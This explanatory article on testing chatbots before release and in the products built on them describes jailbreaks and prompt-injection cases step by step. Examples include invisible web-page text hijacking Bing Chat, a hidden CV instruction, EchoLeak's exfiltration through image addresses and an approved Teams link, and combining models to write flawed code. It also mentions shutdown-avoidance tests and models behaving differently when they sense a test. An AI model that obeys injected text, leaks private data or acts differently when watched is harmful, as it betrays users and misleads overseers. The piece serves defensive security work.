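# Testing chatbots before release and in the products built on them

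## What is tested before a chatbot is released, and what a product adds

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A small number of companies, called model developers, train these models and offer them to others. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many more companies, called product makers, pay for access to a developer's model and build it into a shop assistant, an email program or a coding tool. The result is a third-party product, meaning one that runs on a model its maker did not develop.

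Before releasing a model, its developer runs safety tests on it or commissions outsiders to run them, then publishes the results in a report called a system card. This pre-release testing cannot cover products that other companies later build on the model, such as a shopping chatbot, although many attackers will encounter the model through those products.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a useful example because OpenAI described its testing at length and Microsoft had already put an early version into a public product, the chatbot of its Bing search engine. The model is several generations old, but companies still build products on models in much the same way. A second, hypothetical example is an online garden tool shop that wants an assistant on its website that runs on GPT-4.

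### What the model developer tests

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 people took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. They did red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They started with a guess about where the worst risks lay, tested those areas, and did further rounds as OpenAI added safeguards.

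Some of the testing was for dangerous abilities. Red teamers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and found that GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits for them. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The group judged early versions ineffective at this, but it never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

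The other large part concerned refusals. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm or help with crimes, then used human reviewers and automatic classifiers to measure how often the model produced such content. It also trained the model to decline such requests. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content, but that ways around the safeguards still existed.

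OpenAI acknowledged that these refusal tests were limited because whether a sentence does harm depends on where it appears. A death threat is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. OpenAI therefore concentrated on content that could do harm in any setting, which is sensible for a company that does not know what its customers will build. The garden shop gets a model that usually declines to help launder money. But nobody has tested whether the model will follow the shop's refund policy or keep one customer's address private from another, because the shop's assistant did not yet have a policy or any addresses when the tests were run.

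### What the product maker adds

The shop begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the product maker gives the model before the user speaks. The shop might instruct the model to discuss only garden tools and never to promise a discount. The shop then adds retrieval, which fetches documents and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. The documents are product descriptions, delivery terms and perhaps customer reviews, so the model may now read text written by people the shop doesn't know.

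The shop may then connect tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that searches the web, looks up an order or sends an email. A model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task is an agent. Each tool's permissions matter a great deal, because an order lookup may have access to only the logged-in customer's orders or to every customer's. The product also includes ordinary software, including the login system, the database and the web page that displays the answer.

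*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts all of these parts, along with stored memories, monitoring and human operators, as one system for security purposes, because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Some failures can occur even when the model itself is safe. If the shop's retrieval ignores access rights, for example, a customer can receive someone else's documents.

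OpenAI tested GPT-4 with tools before release. One red teamer connected it to a literature search, a molecule search, a web search, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool for checking whether a compound was on sale. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the red teamer used them to find alternative compounds that could be bought. This was a serious test of what a malicious user could do with a well-equipped model, but in the garden shop the user may be honest and a product review may contain the malicious text. OpenAI concluded more broadly that powerful AI systems should be "evaluated and adversarially tested in context".

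### Roles and the single stream of text

A model in a product reads text from several parties. To keep them apart, developers attach a label to each message. The label is the message's role, and it tells the model how much authority the text has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the intended order, which in the garden shop would look like this:

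| Role | Who or what supplies the text | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The shop | As instructions that outrank the user's |
| User | The customer | As a request to answer, possibly a hostile one |
| Assistant | The model | As its own earlier output, to continue from |
| Tool | A database, a web page, an inbox | As information to use and never to obey |

Models that reason before answering have a further role for that reasoning, which they treat as their own and act on.

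The labels are only text and don't keep the messages separate. The program joins everything, labels included, into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside a model there are no separate categories of data and instruction, "only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or a piece of one.

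Telephone networks once had the same problem. They carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a person who whistled the right tone could control the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the redesign that stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text separately, but a language model has no separate channel for commands.

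At the start of March 2023, OpenAI published a format that labels each piece of text with a role. Its developers wrote that the labels gave an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", a remark quoted in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Three years later, Ye and colleagues tested how much models rely on role labels. They trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal state which role the model had assigned to each piece of text. They used ordinary web text for training and placed the same passages under each label in turn, so the classifier could learn only from the label's effect.

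They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning registered as its own with an average probability of 85 percent. The figure was 83 percent when the researchers removed every label and 85 percent when they labelled the entire conversation as user text, because the model was relying on how the text sounded. The result most relevant to products concerns tool output. In three models, text written the way users write registered as user text with a probability of 79 to 88 percent, even though it was labelled as tool output.

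In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send private data to an outsider, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers have only for models with published weights. Applying the finding to the closed models behind many products is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, since those models also receive labels and content in a single stream.

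A model may still refuse an instruction it finds on a web page because it recognises a familiar attack from its training. Ye and colleagues distinguish this from true recognition of roles. Only the second would protect against attacks that nobody has seen before. David C thinks that training models to favour the right instructions and marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection in databases. The resulting advice is to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and to avoid using a model where the remaining risk is too great.

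### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets the model to break its developer's rules. It works on a bare model with no product around it. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker instead of the product maker or user. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who named the attack in 2022, counts it as prompt injection only if trusted text from an application's maker is combined with untrusted text from somewhere else.

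In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types text into the product that overrides the product maker's instructions. In a harmless example from early 2023, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, typed a message that led Bing's chatbot to reveal its system prompt, including the internal codename Sydney, which Microsoft had told it to keep confidential. How much such a leak matters depends on what the prompt contains. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang rate the exposure of general guidance as minor and the exposure of passwords or private data as a real breach.

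In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and may never open the product. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant adds a line to a CV, invisible to a human reader, telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model fails to separate the recruiter's instructions from the documents it is assessing, the applicant can get an undeserved interview. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the word hijacking for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions. The consequences can be more serious with an agent because it carries out the attacker's task with whatever permissions the product maker gave it.

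Writers use these terms differently. Vice called it direct prompt injection when users jailbroke Bing's chatbot, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a form or a goal of prompt injection. One message can do both. The distinction still helps testers, as the CV example shows. The recruiter's system is permitted to approve applicants for interview and does so every day. A test of whether the model refuses forbidden requests would therefore miss the fault, which lies in whose request the model acted on.

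### GPT-4 and Bing Chat

Testing before release and testing in a product overlapped in early 2023. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing chatbot ran on the model. Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) quotes Microsoft as saying that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had already tried an early version of GPT-4. The product had therefore been public since about 7 February, while OpenAI was still testing the model. OpenAI dates its in-house adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March.

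The first version of *Not what you've signed up for*, a paper on indirect prompt injection by Greshake and colleagues (2023), also came out in February. Before products like Bing Chat existed, they had built mock applications that gave a model simulated access to web search, email, an address book and a memory. Text planted in material the model read could make it send private information to an attacker or email the planted text to other models. In one case, the text stayed in the application's memory and took effect again in a new session.

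After the preprint appeared, the researchers gained access to Bing Chat itself. An optional feature in Microsoft's Edge browser let the chatbot read the page a user had open. The researchers prepared a page with invisible text that made the chatbot talk like a pirate and try to learn the user's real name. In other demonstrations, the chatbot asked for an email address and credit card details. The user only had to chat while the page was open and did not have to ask about it. Willison (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, linked to the demonstration on 1 March, so it took place at least 13 days before GPT-4's release. Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action to protect customers and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge.

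These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but the paper gives no count of how often it failed. Similar attempts on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, depended heavily on context and worked much less well inside larger programs. By then Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a known kind of jailbreak, but Greshake and colleagues found that the jailbreak worked when the text reached Bing Chat through a web page. A tester who only typed into the chat box would have missed this weakness.

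OpenAI knew about the product, since its system card thanks the Bing team for its partnership on safe deployment. The card urges developers to design their tests around real-world use. It also warns of a "system message attack", in which whoever writes the system prompt uses it to get around the safeguards, and ranks this among the most effective ways of breaking the model. The hostile text in that attack comes from the party with the most authority in the product, whereas in the attack on Bing it came from a web page, which should have had no authority. Even in a later revision, the card does not use the term "prompt injection" and reports no test in which the model read material containing an attacker's instructions.

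Developers have since added such tests, and system cards now report the scores. But these scores come from a stand-in product, with tools and documents that the developer chose. The garden shop's assistant reads different documents and has different permissions, so its maker needs to know which attacks become possible only once the product exists.

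## Reading the developer's pre-release test results

By late 2026, the garden shop could build its assistant on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 instead of GPT-4. It wants to know which is hardest to attack through a product review. A system card can help, as long as the shop reads the conditions of each test along with the score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, is a good example to work through. It came out on 1 September and has more than 200 pages. A shop can skip many of them, such as those on biological weapons, automated AI research and the model's welfare. It mainly needs the chapter on harmful requests and the section on prompt injection, which is about nine pages long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, helps with both.

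### What to check before relying on a score

The shop should find out whether the developer tested the model alone or with safeguards around it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos for vetted customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer version. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to see what the model itself would do and Fable 5.1 to see what ordinary customers would get, and it noted which one it had used.

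Pre-release results can mislead when the tested model lacks safeguards that the released product has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives results for coding and computer-use agents that were tested without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Without them, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The production safeguards may stop some of those requests, but readers can't tell how many from that score.

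Safeguards can also change which model answers. Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers, which are programs that flag risky requests. When they flag one, an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Mowshowitz reports that every successful attack in the card's coding test on Fable 5.1 succeeded against a fallback model, as did 21 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test. If a shopper asks the garden shop about a strong weedkiller and a biology classifier wrongly flags the question, the shop may get an older model that is less resistant to attacks, even though it chose Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz wants customers to be able to let the request fail instead.

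Test results also depend on whose product the developer ran the test in. Anthropic's own chat service, claude.ai, has a system prompt with safety instructions. Product makers usually reach the model through the API, a programming interface, and write their own system prompt. Mowshowitz reports that in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, Fable 5.1 responded safely 89 percent of the time on claude.ai and 73 percent through the API. For Fable 5, the figures were 92 and 94 percent. A product maker therefore can't estimate the API score by subtracting a fixed amount from the claude.ai score. The garden shop should start from the API figure, then allow for the effect of its own system prompt.

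The tools in the test deserve the same attention. Anthropic tried prompt injection on agents that write code, operate a computer and browse the web. The browsing agent is most like the shop's assistant, since both read text written by strangers. But an instruction in a garden tool review might ask the shop's assistant for another customer's address, and a browser test would include that attack only if the tester had also built an order system containing addresses.

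The shop should then look at how the testers chose their attacks. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive test changes its attacks in response to the target's behaviour. A model can do well on a static test because its training included similar attacks, which, as Ye and colleagues pointed out, differs from recognising whose instruction it is reading. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with using adaptive attackers in the coding and computer-use tests.

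The length of an attack also matters. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper from the data company Scale AI, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) warn that models that resist jailbreaks in a single message can still be highly vulnerable to jailbreaks that develop over a conversation.

Scores are usually attack success rates, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Fable 5.1's rate in the browser test was 2.64 percent. If the 29 successes that Mowshowitz mentions produced that rate, the attackers made about 1,100 attempts. An attacker who can keep trying has much better odds than 2.64 percent. If each attempt independently had the same chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0264)^*n*, which is about 50 percent after 26 attempts and 93 percent after 100. Real attempts aren't independent,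 so someone who repeats a failed attack will do worse than the formula predicts, and someone who learns from each failure may do better.

Readers can easily miss how long the model reasoned before answering in each test, a setting that product makers can often change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a document about an earlier model, reports safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of usage, and capability tests at the highest. This makes sense for ChatGPT, but a shop that chooses a higher setting would need to check whether the safety scores still hold at that setting.

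### Prompt injection results from three developers

Developers choose their own tests, so the scores in their cards are hard to compare. *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, applies the same test to models from several developers. PromptArmor started from GDPval, an existing set of professional tasks, and added malicious material based on attacks its staff had found in real software. It then measured how often agents did what the attacker wanted, such as leaking data or helping to install ransomware. The table shows its results beside the developers' own, with PromptArmor's 95 percent margins of error in brackets, in percentage points. OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, comes from *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

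| Model | Result | Test conditions | What the result leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% of attacks succeeded, 0% with "auto mode" on | Anthropic's browser test, as Mowshowitz reports it; an older model could take over | Another company's tools, documents and permissions |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own comparison of two of its models | How often attacks would succeed in a given product |
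| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (±4.2) | PromptArmor; professional tasks, medium reasoning effort | Customer service; attacks revised for one product |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (±3.8) | PromptArmor; same conditions | Customer service; attacks revised for one product |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% (±2.9) | PromptArmor; same conditions | Customer service; attacks revised for one product |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (±2.2) | PromptArmor; same conditions | Customer service; attacks revised for one product |

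Anthropic and PromptArmor used different tasks and different attacks, and either difference could explain the gap between 2.64 and 10 percent, so the table does not show that Fable 5.2 is easier to attack than Fable 5.1. Comparing models within PromptArmor's results is fairer. Gemini 4 Carbon's range, 0.2 to 4.6 percent, is entirely below Fable 5.2's, which starts at 5.8 percent. The ranges for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap heavily, so their order could easily change if the test were repeated. The published percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, in which case Gemini 4 Carbon's score comes from five successful attacks.

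PromptArmor has an interest in high attack success rates, and it promotes the benchmark partly on them. The rates are probably higher than casual attackers would achieve, but they aren't an upper limit, because someone who studied a single product for a week could try attacks that PromptArmor did not. GPT-6.2 Astra is too new to appear in the comparison.

The drop to zero with auto mode on may be the most useful part of Anthropic's result for the garden shop. Auto mode is a setting Anthropic offers, and the shop would have to find out whether it is available for an assistant built on the API. If it isn't, 2.64 percent is the better starting point.

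### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for publishing test results both with and without safeguards. A model may give safe answers because it lacks dangerous knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and refuses to share it. These cases look the same until someone gets past the refusals. Testing the model without safeguards shows how much harm could follow if they failed, and repeating the test with them in place shows how well they work.

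FAR.AI tried this on four models that are now old. Its researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to avoid refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be weapon maker might send and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
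|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky if only their knowledge is measured. Measuring only compliance makes o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would probably give an attacker more than a jailbreak of Gemini would. FAR.AI presents the exercise as a proof of concept and chose its cut-offs for acceptable risk arbitrarily.

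When FAR.AI compared the companies in early 2025, OpenAI had published results both with and without safeguards for o1. Anthropic had published only results without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic's 2026 cards come closer to what FAR.AI asked for, because they list the configuration behind each result and sometimes include results both with and without safeguards. This helps product makers, because a shop that saw only the browser test's zero successful attacks would expect none in its own product, even if that product lacked the protection used in the test.

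Wang and colleagues would go further and test each safeguard separately as well as all of them together. A strong safeguard can hide a weak one. If the model and an external classifier miss the same attacks, the classifier may add nothing, and a combined score would not show this.

### Why the gap remains

Even a card that met all these demands would leave the shop's assistant untested. The usual explanation is that there are too many possible products to try. Ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, before anyone has chosen their permissions or the documents the model will read. This explains why Anthropic has not tested the shop's exact setup, but it doesn't excuse leaving out whole types of product. Many shops want roughly the same assistant, and a developer could build one with invented customers and attack it, much as Anthropic already does with coding and browser agents. Wang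 and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations which found that most looked at the model and ignored the setting in which people would use it, an omission that the number of possible products can't fully explain.

A better explanation is that safeguards rest on assumptions a product maker can break. The 89 percent safe-response rate on claude.ai was measured with Anthropic's system prompt, which the garden shop will replace with its own. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Such a claim may gain a user very little on claude.ai, but if the shop lets staff issue refunds by telling the assistant who they are, a customer can claim to be staff too. Anthropic warned of this weakness in its card, but only the shop knows that its refunds depend on such claims.

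Attackers can also study the product after launch. Before Fable 5.1 came out, the outside testers Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests looking for ways around its cybersecurity safeguards, and 10a Labs ran another 6,700 prompts. According to Mowshowitz, neither found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. A popular product might receive that many messages in a day. But testers have advantages too. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker could make 400 calls and return to an earlier point whenever an attempt failed, and it succeeded 4.5 percent of the time. The maker of a live product can make this harder by limiting messages, banning attackers or fixing the flaw, as Wang and colleagues point out. So the time after launch favours attackers mainly when the maker isn't monitoring the product.

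The harm a successful attack can do depends on permissions that the developer does not set. This is the strongest of the explanations because more testing by the developer would not change it. Suppose 2 percent of injected instructions work on the garden shop's assistant. If the assistant can read only the public catalogue, an attacker may get it to recommend the wrong spade. If it can read every customer's orders, the same 2 percent could expose home addresses. Permissions that are safe separately can also be harmful together. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that can safely create a sensitive image and send email, but would do harm by emailing that image to the wrong person.

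Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1 and found awareness of being tested that the model had not put into words. A model that suspects a test might treat a planted instruction more cautiously than it would in real use, which would make its score too good. It is unclear how much this affects prompt injection scores. A product maker's own tests can have the same problem, although a test in the real shop, with real product pages, should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

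### Safe models in combination

The tests so far evaluate one model at a time. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that testing this way can miss a class of misuse. The paper calls a model safe for a harmful task if it fails to complete the task by itself, either because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. In the paper's setup, an attacker has access to a set of models. At each turn, the attacker picks a model, sends it a prompt and reads the output. The attacker succeeds if any output meets the harmful goal within a fixed number of turns. With only one model in the set, this is the ordinary safety test.

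An attacker gains from using a second model when a harmful task has a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A capable model with good safeguards will do the harmless part, and a weaker model with poor safeguards will do the harmful part. The attacker does not have to break the capable model's safeguards, because that model never receives a request it should refuse.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to get models to produce code that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. They paired each of three Claude 3 models with each of five weaker models that anyone could download. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43 percent of cases, while neither exceeded 3 percent alone. The Claude models nearly always refused the harmful request.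 Most of the weaker models nearly always answered, but often could not write working code. The researchers also had single models do both parts of the work, to check whether the gain came merely from splitting it up.

The exact figure of 43 percent deserves some caution. Claude 3 Opus generated the programming problems, and GPT-4, rather than a security specialist, judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 because expert review of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Even a fairly unreliable judge would be unlikely to produce the gap between 3 and 43 percent, particularly as nobody had tuned the attack to score well with it. Jones and colleagues also found the same pattern with explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

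They also found that stronger models made the combinations more effective. Four of the five weaker models did best when paired with Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models. If that trend holds, a developer who improves a model's abilities could make it more useful to an attacker even without weakening its refusals.

In more recent testing of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs' candidate jailbreaks also divided a forbidden task into permitted requests, but Mowshowitz reports that less capable models could have supplied the same results. He argues that a model loses its advantage when an attacker has to break up the work like this. The two findings are compatible. Writing a file-upload program is difficult but innocent, so a strong model helps a lot. In a serious cyberattack, the difficult part may itself look malicious, which would give the safeguards something to detect.

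The result matters most to a product maker when the product contains more than one model. The garden shop might pay for a strong model to answer customers and use a cheap one to summarise reviews. Each could have a good system card, but neither would describe what the two can do when one passes text to the other. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations for as long as a model remains in use, because any new model from another company could combine with it to do something neither can do alone.

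### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model because, as Jones and colleagues summarise it, safety depends on the context in which someone deploys the model. The code experiment supports them. Claude 3 Opus wrote good code for innocent requests, as its developer wanted, and that code still helped an attacker. Wang and colleagues, writing about ordinary products, argue like OpenAI in the GPT-4 card that harm depends on the setting, so no single list of forbidden answers suits every product.

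The product can affect even tests of dangerous abilities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. The teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability.

The opposing view is that a model's resistance to attack carries over to every product built on it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and was more excited by this than by its other scores. If resistance depended entirely on the product, this claim would be of little use to anyone outside Anthropic.

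PromptArmor's results strongly support this view. On the same tasks, success rates ranged from 2.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4 percent for xAI's Grok 4.5. The rate was 33.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reported a large improvement between those two models from its own testing, and the improvement also appeared on these tasks, which another company had designed. Weaknesses can also carry over from a model to the products built on it, and Wang and colleagues note that a single general jailbreak can make many products vulnerable at once.

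Resistance to prompt injection is largely a property of the model, and the evidence suggests that a model that does much better than another in one test will often do better in others. The exact percentages carry over less well. Attacks still succeeded in 10 percent of PromptArmor's cases against Opus 5, the Anthropic model most resistant to injection at the time. Safety also includes what happens after an attack succeeds, and on that point Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. The garden shop can reasonably use published results to prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Grok 4.5. But it has to find out for itself how many people attack the assistant and what the assistant can reach when an attack succeeds, because the harm it should expect depends on both.

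## Mapping where untrusted text enters a product and what it can reach

Before the garden shop attacks its own assistant, it needs a map of what an attacker could use. The map lists every source of text that reaches the model, all the data the model can read, and every way information can leave the product. The tester then traces the paths that lead from an outsider's text to private data and out of the product. Security engineers call this threat modelling. In its guidance on the subject, Microsoft advises makers of AI applications that handle sensitive data to treat all external inputs as untrusted.

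### Making the three lists

For each source of text, the shop should list everyone who can add to it, even those who usually don't. Only the shop's staff can edit the system prompt. Suppliers may write the product descriptions, and anyone can post a review or email the support address. Customers can also type delivery notes on the order form. These notes end up in the order database, where they look like the shop's own records.

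Two other sources are easy to miss. A web link can open the assistant with a question already filled in, so the question may come from the link's author rather than the customer. If the assistant has a memory, text from one conversation can reappear in another, so the shop should trust the memory no more than it trusts the least reliable source that can add to it.

The list of data the model can read should start from the accounts and permissions the assistant actually uses, because these may give it access to far more than a normal answer needs. It should also include the conversation so far, the system prompt, saved memories and details the product loads at the start, such as the customer's name.

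The ways data can leave a product usually take the most work to find. An email tool is an obvious one, but a web address can also carry data. If a link's address contains a customer's postcode, clicking the link sends the postcode to whoever runs the server. Images are riskier than links because a browser requests them without a click. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, therefore counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or even offer the user a link as a possible way to steal data.

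Requests for fonts can also carry data out of a product. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Copilot could display a small web page inside a chat. Microsoft removed image tags from these pages, but a page could still request a font from an outside server, and that request could carry the contents of an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2026. Rehberger also found that the rules on outside addresses differed between the places where Copilot appeared, such as Excel and SharePoint. The garden shop should therefore list the exits separately for its website, its phone app and any screen its staff use.

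Data may also leave through a channel that looks internal. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. The message never left the user's inbox, but it could include images hosted elsewhere, and opening it sent a request containing data to an attacker's server.

### Tracing and ranking the paths

With six sources that outsiders can write to, four kinds of private data and five exits, a product has 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 possible paths. Many can be ruled out because the model never has the untrusted text and the private data in its input together. If a shop's assistant reads reviews in one conversation and looks up orders in another, with no shared memory, a review can't affect what the model does with an order. But if a customer can ask about a spade and then about a delivery in the same conversation,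 the spade's review is still in the model's input when the customer's address is added.

Willison's warning about what he calls the lethal trifecta helps rank the remaining paths. He argues that an agent is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Each is ordinary, and many useful products have all three. Together they let an attacker write an instruction that the model reads, have the model collect private data and receive the result, so removing any one of them breaks the path.

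Paths with all three parts should come first in testing. Among these, the shop can give priority to the ones that expose the most people, that the most outsiders can start, and that need the least action from a victim. Four of the shop's paths might look like this:

| Outsider's text | Private data | Way out | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the support address | Every customer's orders | Email tool | First, because one success could expose all customers |
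| Product review | The logged-in customer's address | Image in the answer | Second, because it exposes one customer at a time but needs no click |
| Delivery note | Other orders open on a staff screen | Link in the answer | Third, because a member of staff has to click |
| Product review | None, only the public catalogue | Link in the answer | Later, unless the assistant gains access to private data |

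The shop should keep the map after testing because a later change could supply the part missing from the last path. Someone could do this by adding an order lookup to the catalogue assistant, perhaps without touching the code that handles reviews.

Only a few percent of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against the most resistant models of late 2026, so Willison's June 2025 claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three parts is too strong for those models. The ranking still holds because it depends on what an attacker gains from a success, and an attacker can keep trying. For the same reason, Willison distrusts products advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers "very much a failing grade" in web security.

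The warning is about stolen data, so it misses some other harms. For example, a customer review could persuade the assistant to issue a refund even if the assistant can't read private data or send data out. The shop should mark every tool that can change something and also trace the paths from untrusted text to those tools.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's private data to an outsider. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

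Copilot ran on GPT-4. When an employee asked a question, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and added what it found to the model's prompt. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send them an email. The model could therefore read both untrusted content and private data, and its answers could contain links and images.

The attack began with an email in an employee's mailbox. The researchers had made it relevant to many common workplace questions, so that Copilot's retrieval was likely to pick it up along with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions in the email and put private information into the address of an image. When the browser requested the image, the information went to the researchers' server. The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to open the email or click on anything, which is why Ravia calls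 the attack "zero-click". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, includes the use of Copilot among the attack's conditions.

Microsoft had a defence at almost every step:

| Barrier | What it was for | Why it failed | What the failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | To keep hostile instructions from reaching the model | The email read like a message to an employee and did not mention AI | The model read an outsider's instructions |
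| Link removal | To take links to outside sites out of answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link | Data could leave if the employee clicked |
| Image removal | To take outside images out of answers | The filter had the same gap for images | The browser tried to send the data without a click |
| List of approved web addresses | To stop the browser loading images from anywhere else | A Teams address on the list would fetch other addresses on request | The data reached an outside server |
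| Source references | To show which documents an answer drew on | The model obeyed an instruction to leave the email out | The employee could not see where the answer came from |

Each barrier worked on the cases its designers had in mind. The list of approved addresses stopped the researchers' first attempt to load an image from their own server. They then searched the list for an address that would forward a request. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, did so only if the victim accepted an invitation, but the Teams address had no such condition. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

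That effort explains why several defences gave less protection than one might expect. If four barriers each stop 90 percent of attacks, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. This calculation suits attackers who choose their methods at random, but a filter that misses one way of writing a link misses it every time. Once the researchers had found the gaps in the link filter, the image filter and the address list, those barriers no longer reduced their chances of success. The attack then depended on whether Copilot would retrieve the email and whether the classifier and the model would let it take effect.

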